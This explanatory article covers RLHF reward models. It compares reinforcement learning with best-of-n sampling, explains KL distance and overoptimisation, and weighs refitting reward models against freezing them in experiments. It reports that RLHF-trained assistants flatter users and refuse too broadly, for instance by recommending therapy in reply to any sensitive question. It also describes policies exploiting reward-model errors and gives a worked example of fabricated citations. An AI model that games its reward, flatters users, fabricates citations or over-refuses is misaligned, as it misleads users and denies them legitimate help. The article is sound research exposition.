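# Reward models refit on the policy's own samples, and fair comparison of reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling

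## Two ways to use a reward model, and why they are compared

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to turn a text-predicting language model into a chat assistant. People read pairs of answers and mark the better one. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those judgements so that it can score any answer, then use the scores to steer the first model, the policy. (Anthropic calls its reward model a preference model.) The two main ways to do this are reinforcement learning (RL) and best-of-n sampling. RL adjusts the policy until its answers score higher. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged, draws n answers to each question and returns the highest-scoring one.

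Assistants trained with RLHF are known to flatter users, agree with their mistakes, dodge harmless requests, answer different questions in much the same style, and state false things confidently. The cause isn't obvious. RL might produce these faults, in which case a developer could avoid them by using best-of-n sampling instead. Or the reward model might give faulty answers high scores. In that case, any strong selection by that reward model would bring the faults out, and the developer would need to fix the human comparisons used to train it. Both methods use a reward model but only one uses RL, so comparing them looks like a way to find the cause.

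In *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Buck (2022) saw no reason to think RLHF is worse than generating many outputs and having another model pick the best. A commenter, davidad, disagreed. Davidad argued that raters approve of answers that look well reasoned, and that in ordinary text such answers also tend to be coherent. In davidad's view, filtering a model's samples preserves that association, while RL pushes the model to produce answers that look well reasoned whether or not they are coherent.

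The dispute is still open. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that sycophancy, the habit of affirming what the user believes, is "often explained as a product of RLHF training". *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) says it is often unclear whether the reward signal, the optimisation algorithm or their interaction drives the increase in sycophancy.

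### Fitting the reward model

Suppose a person who sees prompt $x$ prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$. Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model of such choices, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, write as

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $r$ is the score. Equal scores mean even odds. A lead of one point means that people should choose the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training minimises the pairwise logistic loss

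$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all the labelled pairs. A pair in which the preferred answer leads by two points adds 0.13 to the sum; a pair in which it trails by two adds 2.13, so the mistakes dominate. The reward model itself is usually a pretrained language model whose final layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number.

Only differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt are meaningful. Adding five points to every answer's score changes neither the probabilities nor the loss, so a score of 7 means nothing on its own. A two-point lead predicts how often people will choose one answer over another, but it doesn't measure how much better that answer is. If nearly everyone slightly prefers the politer of two answers, that answer gets a large lead.

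Raters' habits therefore end up in the score. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public helpfulness data in terms of 23 features, then predicted the human choice from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive. Raters also tended to prefer truthful answers, and no single feature changed the probability of preference by more than about 6 percentage points. The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data, so even a large reward model gets more than a quarter of such choices wrong.

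### Selecting answers and training on them

Best-of-n sampling is also called rejection sampling or reranking. It doesn't change the model's weights, but it uses more compute at inference because every reply requires n drafts. This extra compute can confound a comparison with RL. In WebGPT, a web-browsing model from OpenAI, best-of-64 beat the RL model. OpenAI's post on the mathematics of best-of-n suggests this was partly because the model could visit many more websites over 64 attempts.

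Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which Meta used for Llama 2, starts the same way, by sampling several answers per prompt and keeping only the highest-scoring. The developer then trains the policy on the kept answers with ordinary next-token prediction. This changes the weights, and afterwards the policy needs only one draft per question. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same title as the survey, calls it one of the most widely used and least documented methods in the field. Developers apply it after instruction tuning, after RL, or at both points. In a paper, "rejection sampling" may refer to either a way of answering or a way of training.

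RL changes the weights too. Its usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

averaged over prompts, where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the most common algorithm, samples answers from the current policy, scores them, and makes the ones that did better than expected more likely and the others less so. It clips the ratio of new to old probabilities so that no single update moves the policy far.

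In theory, both methods reweight the starting policy's answers according to their scores. The exact solution to the RL objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales. Best-of-n multiplies it by $nU^{n-1}$, where $U$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher. Shapira and colleagues prove that under either weighting, a trait becomes more common exactly when it correlates positively with the weight. If sycophantic answers are concentrated at the top of the score range, both methods produce more sycophancy. If the starting policy almost never agrees with false claims, neither method has much sycophancy to amplify.

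The exponential weight depends on the size of the score and the best-of-n weight only on its rank, so one extreme score can affect them very differently. A commenter under Buck's post, LawrenceC, imagined a million ordinary sentences with scores spread from 0 to 100 and one adversarial sentence with a score of 100,000. Sampling only from sentences that score above 99 returns the adversarial one about once in 10,000 tries, and best-of-100 has the same odds. Under the exponential weights, a $\beta$ that makes a 100-point sentence only 10% likelier than a 0-point one multiplies the odds of the adversarial sentence by about $e^{95}$, and the policy outputs almost nothing else. Best-of-n also often returns the adversarial sentence when n is large enough. With n at a million, that sentence is among the drafts 63% of the time and wins whenever it is.

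Sam Marks, in the same thread, gave an example supporting davidad's side. A model mixes three components. The first produces text that is true and persuasive, the second text that is only true, and the third text that is only persuasive. The reward measures persuasiveness. Selecting persuasive samples from a fixed mixture also selects true ones, because the first component produces text that is both. RL can change the mixture, and if the third component is the most persuasive on average, RL gives it all the weight and the model loses the components that produce true text. Paul Christiano replied that, with a KL penalty, this happens only because the toy model cannot represent the reweighted distribution that RL is supposed to reach. Marks doubted that the example had much to do with the failures people observe in RLHF, since those failures also occur under best-of-n. The disagreement seems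 to depend on how closely a real network trained with PPO approaches the ideal solution, which can't be worked out algebraically.

### KL distance and overoptimisation

A fair comparison also needs a measure of how hard each method has pushed. The usual one is the KL distance (Kullback–Leibler divergence) of the optimised policy from the starting policy:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

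With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For RL, researchers estimate this quantity from samples. For best-of-n the ratio inside the logarithm is the weight $nU^{n-1}$, and averaging its logarithm over the winning answers gives

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{best-of-}n} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For n = 64 that is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats. The formula doesn't depend on the reward model, so best-of-64 moves about 3.2 nats whether the scores track truth or flattery.

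| n | log n | log n − (n−1)/n |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 2.77 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 4.16 | 3.17 |
| 4,096 | 8.32 | 7.32 |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 10.00 |

The distance grows only with the logarithm of n, so best-of-n soon becomes impractical for optimising hard. OpenAI reports that in settings such as summarisation, RL typically reached about 10 nats before quality by the true standard began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 drafts per answer to reach the same distance. OpenAI also warns that nats are not equivalent across the two methods, since at small distances best-of-n achieves more improvement per nat than RL does.

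The formula is exact only if the starting policy never gives the same answer twice. A policy that always replies with the same word is unchanged by best-of-64, so its true KL distance is zero. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) therefore lists the expression as an upper bound. Some papers use plain log n instead, as this one does when it pairs a best-of-n policy with an RL policy of fixed KL budget. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) describes a simple estimator that is too high by the missing (n−1)/n. This gap approaches one nat as n grows. Under the log n convention, 10 nats corresponds to an n of about 22,000, so two papers that both claim to match the methods at equal KL may have matched them at different points.

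Researchers call the score being optimised the proxy reward, and the separate standard by which they judge success, whether human raters or a larger model, the gold reward. Overoptimisation is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of verbose, confident-sounding answers that score well without helping anyone. Overoptimisation can also occur with best-of-n sampling. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites earlier work in which the performance of best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased.

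### What experiments on the faults have found

The clearest evidence that the reward model matters comes from changing the scorer while keeping the sampler fixed. Sharma and colleagues prompted a version of Claude 1.3 to agree with users' misconceptions, drew 4,096 answers per misconception, and used different scorers to choose the best one. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the answers selected by the Claude 2 preference model were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an idealised scorer that always ranked truthful answers first.

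Shapira and colleagues found the same dependence from prompt to prompt. For each of a set of questions where the user suggests something false, they scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. As n grew, best-of-n raised sycophancy on those prompts and lowered it on the others. A PPO-trained model was also more sycophantic than its supervised starting point, but they report this only for the whole set of prompts, so it doesn't show whether the effect of RL differs between the two groups in the same way.

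Sharma and colleagues also ran both methods against the Claude 2 preference model. In one test, the user asks for an analysis of a poem but credits it to the wrong poet, and the researchers count how often the model repeats the error. The model repeated it less often with best-of-n and more often with RL. RL may not explain the difference, because the starting policies also differed. The best-of-n samples came from a helpful-only Claude 1.3, while the RL run was the one that produced Claude 2. Sharma and colleagues left the interaction between preference model and algorithm to future work.

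The case against RL is strongest on loss of variety. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, using the same reward model for PPO and best-of-16. They then measured how varied each method's summaries were across 500 posts, with one summary per post. PPO's summaries were slightly less varied than the supervised model's, while best-of-16's were at least as varied as the supervised model's on two of the three measures. The reward model alone can't explain this difference. However, the effect is small, and Kirk and colleagues took n = 16 and $\beta$ = 0.05 from earlier work and preliminary trials, without matching the methods on KL distance. PPO lost much more variety among repeated summaries of the same post, but the paper gives no best-of-n figure for comparison.

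Comparisons drawn from working assistants have a further difficulty. A reward model learns from answers that some policy wrote, and its scores are most trustworthy for similar answers. According to *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026), developers most commonly sample the candidates from a single base model. Anthropic and Meta have trained assistants in repeated rounds, in which people label the newest policy's answers and the developers refit the reward model before optimising again. Each policy's answers therefore help shape the reward model that trains its successor, and an RL model from a late round may differ from a best-of-n baseline in its reward model as well as its method. The difference between them then mixes an optimiser effect, from using RL instead of best-of-n under the same reward model, with a signal effect, from using a different reward model under the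 same optimiser.

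## The case for refitting the reward model as the policy changes

Anthropic and Meta refit their reward models for reasons unrelated to comparing RL with best-of-n sampling. A reward model is most reliable on answers similar to the labelled ones it was trained on. The more the policy is optimised for higher scores, the less its answers resemble those. Developers who take this view conclude that they must collect new labels on the policy's answers as it changes.

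Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, state that a preference model is only "locally accurate". If it was trained on the starting policy's answers, it is accurate on similar answers and often inaccurate on others. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, explain overoptimisation the same way. The proxy reward tracks the gold reward early in training, while the policy still produces the kind of answer that people labelled, and diverges from it once the policy produces other kinds.

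RL can move a policy a long way. The best-of-n weight, $nU^{n-1}$, never exceeds n, so best-of-16 can make an answer at most 16 times as likely as it was under the starting policy. RL has no such limit. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) cite Anthropic's training curves for an average ratio above $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion, though over an answer of 128 tokens (the word fragments a model writes one at a time) this is a factor of only about 1.2 per token. Still, they think it unlikely that a developer could find the best policy from data collected entirely in advance.

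Labeled answers from another model may be even further from what the policy writes. Ye and colleagues considered using Google's Gemma-7B-it to write the answers for training the smaller Gemma-2B-it. Across 15,000 prompts, the average KL divergence between the two models was 456.4.

### Anthropic's online RLHF

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes three stages of data collection. Crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two answers at each turn and chose the more helpful and honest one. In separate red-teaming chats, they tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the more harmful of the two.

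In the first stage, the only model available was a 52-billion-parameter "context-distilled" one, which Anthropic had trained to behave without a prompt like an ordinary model prompted with examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Comparisons of its answers formed the base dataset, and Anthropic trained a preference model on them. In the second stage, the context-distilled model generated k answers, most often 16, and the preference model selected which to show. In the third, crowdworkers talked to policies trained with RL.

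| Data | Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | Best-of-k from the context-distilled model, mostly k = 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | RL policies, updated roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | none |

The third stage is what Anthropic calls iterated online RLHF. Each round went as follows.

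1. Train the best policy possible against the current preference model, using PPO.
2. Let crowdworkers chat with that policy and compare its answers.
3. Mix the new comparisons with all the earlier ones and train new preference models on the mixture.
4. Train new policies against the new preference models, then repeat.

Anthropic trained a new model each round, although "online" usually means that one model keeps learning as data arrive. Every RL policy started from the context-distilled model, so a policy passed none of its weights to the next one. It influenced the next one through comparisons of its answers and the conversations around them, which Anthropic reused as training prompts.

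Anthropic's term "static" can also mislead. It covers the base and rejection-sampling data, as opposed to the online data, but an earlier preference model had selected many of the answers in the rejection-sampling data. A preference model trained on the whole static dataset was therefore already refit, before any comparisons came from RL policies.

### Why Anthropic refit, and how well the evidence supports it

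RL needs calibrated reward scores. Bai and colleagues checked the calibration of preference models by comparing the gap between two responses' scores with how often people preferred the higher-scored response. Models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, so people preferred a response that scored two points higher about 88% of the time. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident.

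When Bai and colleagues measured the reward model's accuracy only on pairs in which both answers scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They list three causes: good answers may be harder to tell apart, the data contain few of them, and two high-scoring answers tend to have similar scores. Labeling a better policy's answers addresses the shortage of data but not the other two causes, so the drop in accuracy alone doesn't show how much refitting would help.

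In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether RL exploits a preference model's errors. They split the static data in half, trained a preference model on each half, and optimised policies against one while scoring them with the other. The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the preference model used for training gave the higher average score, which suggests that the policy had learned to exploit that model's errors. Larger preference models were more robust to this.

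This is good evidence that RL can overfit a preference model. It is weaker evidence that the fix must be data from the newest policy, because the two preference models disagreed even though their data came from the same mixture of sources. More comparisons from those same sources might also have narrowed the gap. Bai and colleagues call the test inconclusive because it can miss errors that both preference models share.

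From these results they inferred that preference models lack data at high scores, and proposed online RLHF to supply it. They hypothesized that a policy trained to score highly would write high-scoring answers, and that the next preference model would be better calibrated at high scores if people labeled those answers. Their data supported the first part of this hypothesis. The rejection-sampling data contained better answers than the base data, and the online data contained better ones still, as scored by the final preference model. In an experiment with equal-sized datasets, crowdworkers also preferred the policy trained on the newer mixture.

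Even after refitting, the final scores were unreliable. The last preference model, trained on all the data, still predicted much larger gains from RL than crowdworkers' choices showed. A significant part of the gap came from a difference between the conversations used in training and in testing. During training, the policy wrote only the last reply in a conversation that other models had produced. In the crowdworkers' tests, the policies being compared also wrote every earlier reply. Changes in the prompts, as well as in the answers, can therefore make a preference model out of date.

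Anthropic was also concerned that RL tends to lower a policy's entropy, which makes its answers less varied, and that comparisons of near-identical answers add little new information. Bai and colleagues partly addressed this by deploying several snapshots at once, from different points in RL training and from different rounds. This also let them compare the snapshots. The online data therefore came from a mixture of recent policies, including the newest.

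### What new labels can't repair

An early failure at Anthropic shows the limits of collecting more data, even though it looks like a clear case for new labels on high-scoring samples. Many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. Their harmlessness scores had reached the upper tail of the training data, while their helpfulness scores were still well within its range.

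Bai and colleagues doubted that more labels of the same kind would help. Crowdworkers in the red-teaming chats had been choosing the more harmful answer, which steered each conversation towards worse behaviour. As a result, the preference models' training data contained almost no sophisticated replies to harmful requests beyond the first turn. And if a flat refusal counts as the least harmful reply, it is easy to learn and hard to improve on. Refitting on the newest policy's answers would have meant asking the same crowdworkers to choose the more harmful answer again. Anthropic partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in RL, and planned to ask crowdworkers to choose the best answer in future.

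Raters' habits cause a similar difficulty. The static preference model scored a fluent but subtly wrong explanation of American presidential elections much higher than an answer that admitted ignorance. Bai and colleagues suggest that the model may have erred because Anthropic staff wrote the example by hand, while the model was trained only on model-written answers. That would be a coverage failure, and broader data could fix it. But they also say they didn't expect crowdworkers to check many facts, and they report that crowdworkers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. If the labels reflect a preference for confident falsehoods, new labels will reflect it too.

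Refitting is relevant to the dispute over what causes sycophancy. It should help when a policy has found text that the reward model rates higher than people do. But if people themselves reward agreement, a refit reward model will learn that preference more accurately.

Reward models do not always fail on unfamiliar text. Almost all of Anthropic's comparisons involved 52-billion-parameter models, so a much smaller policy's answers would differ from the preference model's training data. Policies more than fifty times smaller still improved, though their training was less stable. The preference models also gave significantly lower scores to replies marked harmful in Bot Adversarial Dialogues, an outside dataset that was probably very different from their training data. The claim that a reward model is reliable only near its training data is therefore too strong if taken literally. Reliability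 falls with distance from that data, but neither result shows how quickly.

### Llama 2's weekly batches

Meta ran a similar process on a larger scale (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *LLAMA 2*). It first trained a chat model on 27,540 written demonstrations. Annotators then wrote prompts and compared pairs of answers, which were sampled from two different model variants at varying temperatures (temperature controls how random the sampling is). They also rated how much better the chosen answer was, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

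Meta collected the comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last and totaled 1,418,091. The last four batches hold about 55% of the total, so a reward model trained on all the data would learn mostly from them. As the data accumulated, Meta trained better reward models and used them to produce successive chat models, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5.

Until V4, Meta used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning. In each round, it sampled answers from the most recent 70-billion-parameter (70B) model and scored them with the best reward model available at the time. It fine-tuned smaller models on the answers selected from the 70B model. After V4, Meta applied PPO to the rejection-sampling checkpoint before sampling again.

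Touvron and colleagues considered it important to collect preferences on the latest Llama 2-Chat models' answers before each new round of tuning. Each improvement in the model changed the distribution of its answers, and they warn that reward-model accuracy "can quickly degrade if not exposed to this new sample distribution". They support this warning with a citation to earlier work on over-specialised models rather than a measurement of how much accuracy a Llama 2 reward model lost.

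Touvron and colleagues also gave the reward model a narrower job, which was to learn human preferences over Llama 2-Chat's answers "rather than *any model* outputs". This is the purest form of the case for refitting, since a reward model can do that job even if it misjudges other models' answers. In practice, though, Meta started its reward models on public comparison datasets, about 1.5 million pairs in all, and kept those datasets in the mixture after collecting its own data. The researchers saw no harm from the public data and thought it might help the reward model generalise and prevent the policy from exploiting the reward model's weaknesses.

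Meta also built its reward models from chat-model checkpoints, so that the reward model and the policy would have the same knowledge. Touvron and colleagues warn that a mismatch in information could otherwise lead the reward model to favour hallucinations, which are confident false statements. A policy may learn facts that an old reward model lacks, or make claims that the reward model cannot check, and new labels alone may not close that gap.

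To check for overoptimisation, Meta also scored its models with a more general reward model trained on varied public data. The two scores had not diverged, and Touvron and colleagues hypothesise that the repeated updates may have helped prevent this. They could not be sure, because Meta did not do a parallel run with an unchanged reward model.

Llama 2 also shows two drawbacks of refitting. As the policies improved, annotators marked more pairs as "negligibly better / unsure" and fewer as "significantly better". On Meta's helpfulness test set, the final helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the clearest pairs but only 54.7% of the closest ones, barely better than guessing. Refitting requires comparisons of a strong policy's answers, but each of these comparisons gives the reward model less to learn from.

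The other drawback is that it is hard to tell later what refitting achieved. Meta asked annotators to begin with simple prompts and move on to harder ones, so later batches differ from earlier ones in their questions as well as their answers. Anthropic's pool of crowdworkers also changed during its project, and Bai and colleagues think the pool's quality probably improved. In both pipelines, a newer reward model reflects a newer policy, more data, different prompts and perhaps better raters, so the effect of switching to it combines the effects of all these changes.

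### Refitting without reinforcement learning

Refitting a reward model does not require RL, although accounts of it usually appear under the heading of RLHF. Anthropic did its first refit on optimised answers without RL. A preference model selected among samples, people compared the selections, and Anthropic trained a new preference model on the comparisons. Of Anthropic's 118,000 helpfulness comparisons, 52,000 (44%) came from best-of-k sampling and 22,000 (19%) from RL policies.

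At Meta, rejection-sampling fine-tuning produced the versions before V4, and their answers went to annotators, so Meta had refit the reward model several times before it introduced PPO. Touvron and colleagues note that repeated updates also made the two training methods more similar. Within a round, PPO samples from a policy that changes after every update, while rejection-sampling fine-tuning samples from a fixed one. Across rounds, both sample from a policy that earlier training has changed.

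A developer who wanted to avoid RL could run the whole loop with best-of-n, though refitting the reward model would probably be less urgent. A single use of best-of-16 makes any answer at most 16 times as likely as it was under the starting policy. If the starting policy wrote the labelled answers, any answer that best-of-16 returns could have appeared in the data. Repeated rejection-sampling fine-tuning loses this protection. If each round reproduced the best-of-16 distribution exactly, four rounds could raise an answer's probability by a factor of up to $16^4$, or 65,536.

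### Batch online learning

Xiong and colleagues turned this practice into a formal problem, citing Anthropic's and Meta's weekly cycles as the model for it. They assume that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with some true reward $r^*$. A policy's value $J(\pi)$ is the usual RL objective with $r^*$ as the reward. Suppose a developer has only an estimated reward $\hat r$ and finds the policy $\hat\pi$ that is optimal for it. Compared with the truly optimal policy $\pi^*$, the loss is

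$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r^* - \hat r] + \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r - r^*] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\hat\pi)$$

averaged over prompts. The middle term on the right is the case for refitting in one expression. It measures how much the reward model overrates answers written by the very policy that was optimised against it. Accuracy on the starting policy's answers doesn't control this term, but labels on $\hat\pi$'s answers bear on it directly.

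The first term concerns answers that the ideal policy would write and the reward model underrates. Labelling only the current policy's answers may never reveal these, because the current policy has learned to avoid them. For this reason the procedure uses two policies. In each of T rounds:

- the developer fits $\hat r$ to all the comparisons so far and computes the main policy, always measuring KL distance from the original starting policy;
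- the developer chooses a second policy to supply the other half of each comparison;
- for each of m new prompts, each policy writes one answer, a person picks between them, and the result joins the data.

If the initial data already have good coverage, the starting policy can serve as the second policy. Otherwise the second policy should write answers whose comparison with the main policy's would be most informative. Xiong and colleagues describe each answer by a list of numerical features $\phi$ and measure the uncertainty about a pair as

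$$\|\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$$

where the matrix $\Sigma$ sums up the feature differences in all the pairs labelled so far. Imagine data with many pairs that differ in length and few that differ in whether the answer corrects the user. The uncertainty is then low for a long answer against a short one, and high for a correction against an agreement. Anthropic's mixed snapshots and Meta's mixed variants are rougher ways of getting the same variety.

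The formal setting doesn't depend on how a developer finds the optimal policy for $\hat r$. PPO is one way to approximate it, and Xiong and colleagues also build versions without PPO. Their analysis assumes that the true reward is a linear function of the features and stays fixed from round to round. It also treats whatever people prefer as correct, so if raters like flattery, $r^*$ is higher for flattery and a policy that flatters them counts as successful.

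The same paper offers an alternative for developers who can't collect new labels. They can subtract an uncertainty penalty from each score, which lowers the scores of answers unlike the labelled ones. Xiong and colleagues prove that this "pessimistic" method also works, with a guarantee that depends on how well the existing data cover the policy the developer hopes to find. So the local accuracy of reward models doesn't by itself make refitting necessary. A developer can instead keep the policy where the reward model is accurate, though it may then miss better answers elsewhere.

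### New answers without new human labels

Anthropic's and Meta's accounts date from 2022 and 2023, so they don't show how developers train assistants in 2026. *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* reports that most developers sample their candidates from a single base model. If so, labelling samples from successive optimised policies is not the norm. Cost is an obvious obstacle, since most research groups can't afford weekly human labelling on Meta's scale.

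Dong and colleagues designed their recipe around that obstacle. They trained a preference model on public datasets beforehand and used it in place of human raters. In each round, the policy wrote new answers, the preference model labelled them, and the policy learned from the labels by direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. The preference model stayed fixed throughout, even though each round's comparisons used new answers from the current policy.

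Dong and colleagues cite several studies in which training a policy on comparisons of its own recent answers beat training it on a fixed dataset, even when the reward model judging those answers had learned only from that same dataset. The studies added no new human judgements, so the improvement can't have come from people correcting the reward model's mistakes about the new answers. Dong and colleagues conjecture that a reward model generalises better than a policy does. If they are right, some of the benefit that developers attribute to keeping the reward model current comes from training the policy on its own recent answers, which a developer can do with a frozen reward model.

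## The case for freezing one reward model before comparing

Refitting the reward model may produce a better assistant, but it makes the RL step's contribution harder to measure. Suppose a developer compares an RL policy from a late round of refitting with a best-of-n baseline that uses the first reward model, and the RL policy flatters users less. The difference may come from RL, or from the newer reward model, which might have improved best-of-n just as much. To credit the difference to the RL step, the developer has to hold everything else fixed, including the reward model.

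No single text seems to contain the full argument for freezing one reward model before comparing RL with best-of-n sampling. The argument is based on how researchers design controlled experiments, often on related questions.

### Precedents in experimental practice

The closest precedent is a comparison of two RL algorithms, PPO and the older trust region policy optimisation (TRPO). PPO began as a refinement of TRPO, and many people credited its better results to its clipping step. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the standard PPO code also contained nine adjustments that the TRPO baselines lacked. They trained simulated robots with each algorithm, with and without such adjustments, using at least 80 agents for each estimate. The adjustments affected performance significantly more than the choice of algorithm did.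 Two of the nine, scaling and clipping the reward, change the signal that the algorithm learns from, so earlier comparisons of PPO with TRPO were partly comparisons of different rewards.

*Mirror Descent Policy Optimization* (2020) reports that TRPO consistently beat PPO, both when the two algorithms had the same extras and when neither had them. PPO's reputation may therefore have come from an unequal comparison. An RL policy with a refit reward model could have the same kind of advantage over a best-of-n baseline with an old one.

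Work on language models follows the same rule. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) tests whether training a policy on its own fresh answers beats training it on a fixed dataset. Comparing online PPO with offline DPO would change the algorithm as well as the data, so the experiment used DPO for both, with the same starting checkpoint and hyperparameters. The policy trained on fresh answers still wrote summaries that GPT-4o rated higher.

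The starting policy needs to be chosen with the same care. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a study of how RL policies exploit flawed rewards, uses two small models that it classes as pre-RL, because earlier RL could interact with the exploitation or mask it. It notes that since DeepSeek-R1, major model families have included RL in their default training. This also affects best-of-n baselines, because sampling from a policy that has already been through RL doesn't show what a developer would get by avoiding RL.

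### The optimiser effect and the signal effect

Let $J(m, r)$ be the outcome by the gold standard when method $m$ uses reward model $r$. Call the original reward model $r_0$ and the refit one $r_1$. The developer in the opening example has measured $J(\text{RL}, r_1) - J(\text{BoN}, r_0)$, where BoN stands for best-of-n. Adding and subtracting $J(\text{BoN}, r_1)$ splits this difference in two:

$$J(\text{RL},r_1)-J(\text{BoN},r_0)=\underbrace{\big[J(\text{RL},r_1)-J(\text{BoN},r_1)\big]}_{\text{optimiser effect}}+\underbrace{\big[J(\text{BoN},r_1)-J(\text{BoN},r_0)\big]}_{\text{signal effect}}$$

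The comparison is missing a result for best-of-n with the refit reward model, which is easy to obtain because best-of-n involves no training. A developer who has kept the drafts only needs to score them again with $r_1$ and judge the new winners.

The same total also splits another way, through RL with the original reward model:

$$J(\text{RL},r_1)-J(\text{BoN},r_0)=\big[J(\text{RL},r_1)-J(\text{RL},r_0)\big]+\big[J(\text{RL},r_0)-J(\text{BoN},r_0)\big]$$

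Here the signal effect comes first and the optimiser effect second. Both equations are always true, but they can give different values for the optimiser effect because one uses $r_1$ and the other uses $r_0$. If the values differ, the optimiser and the reward model interact, and the size of RL's effect depends on which reward model is used.

An invented example shows how large the interaction can be. A starting policy fabricates a citation in 1% of its answers. The original reward model scores answers with a fabricated citation 3 and plain answers 0, perhaps because raters like citations and rarely check them. The developer trains a policy with RL, asks raters to check its citations, and refits the reward model on their choices. The new reward model scores answers with a fabricated citation −3 and plain answers 0.

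Assume that RL reaches its ideal solution with $\beta = 0.5$, so that it samples each answer in proportion to its starting probability times $e^{\text{score}/0.5}$. Under $r_0$, a fabrication's weight is $e^6$, or about 403, and the share of fabrications is

$$\frac{0.01\times 403}{0.01\times 403+0.99}\approx 0.80$$

Best-of-16 returns a fabrication whenever at least one of the 16 drafts contains one, which happens with probability $1-0.99^{16}$, or about 0.15. Under $r_1$, RL fabricates about once in 40,000 answers, and best-of-16 fabricates only if all 16 drafts contain a fabrication.

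| Share of answers with a fabricated citation | Under $r_0$ | Under $r_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| RL, $\beta$ = 0.5 | 80.3% | 0.0025% |
| Best-of-16 | 14.9% | effectively 0 |

Under the original reward model, $r_0$, RL produced fabrications more than five times as often as best-of-16. A developer who instead compares RL under $r_1$ with best-of-16 under $r_0$ sees almost no fabrications from RL and a rate of 14.9% from best-of-16, and may conclude that RL prevents fabrication.

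If $J$ is the share of answers without a fabrication, RL under $r_1$ leads by 14.9 percentage points. Splitting this lead through best-of-16 under $r_1$ gives an optimiser effect of about zero and a signal effect of 14.9 points. Splitting it through RL under $r_0$ gives a signal effect of 80.3 points and an optimiser effect of −65.4. RL therefore does about as well as best-of-16 under the refit reward model but much worse under the original one. A researcher who freezes a reward model has to say which one, and can claim an optimiser effect only for that one.

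There is also a theoretical reason to expect interactions in real systems. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the speed at which RL improves a policy depends on the reward variance, a measure of how widely the reward model separates the scores of answers the policy is likely to give. The training time needed to raise the expected reward by a set amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the lower bound on training time is ten times larger. A reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still give them such similar scores that RL makes almost no progress.

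Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so it doesn't have this problem. A perfectly accurate reward model always selects the best draft, even if that draft scores only slightly higher than the rest. Replacing it with a less accurate model that spreads the scores more widely could speed up RL and make best-of-n worse. The theory assumes exact gradients, which real training only estimates, but Razin and colleagues' experiments on models of up to 8 billion parameters agree with it. In some of these experiments, RL did better with a proxy reward than with the ground-truth reward because the proxy had higher variance.

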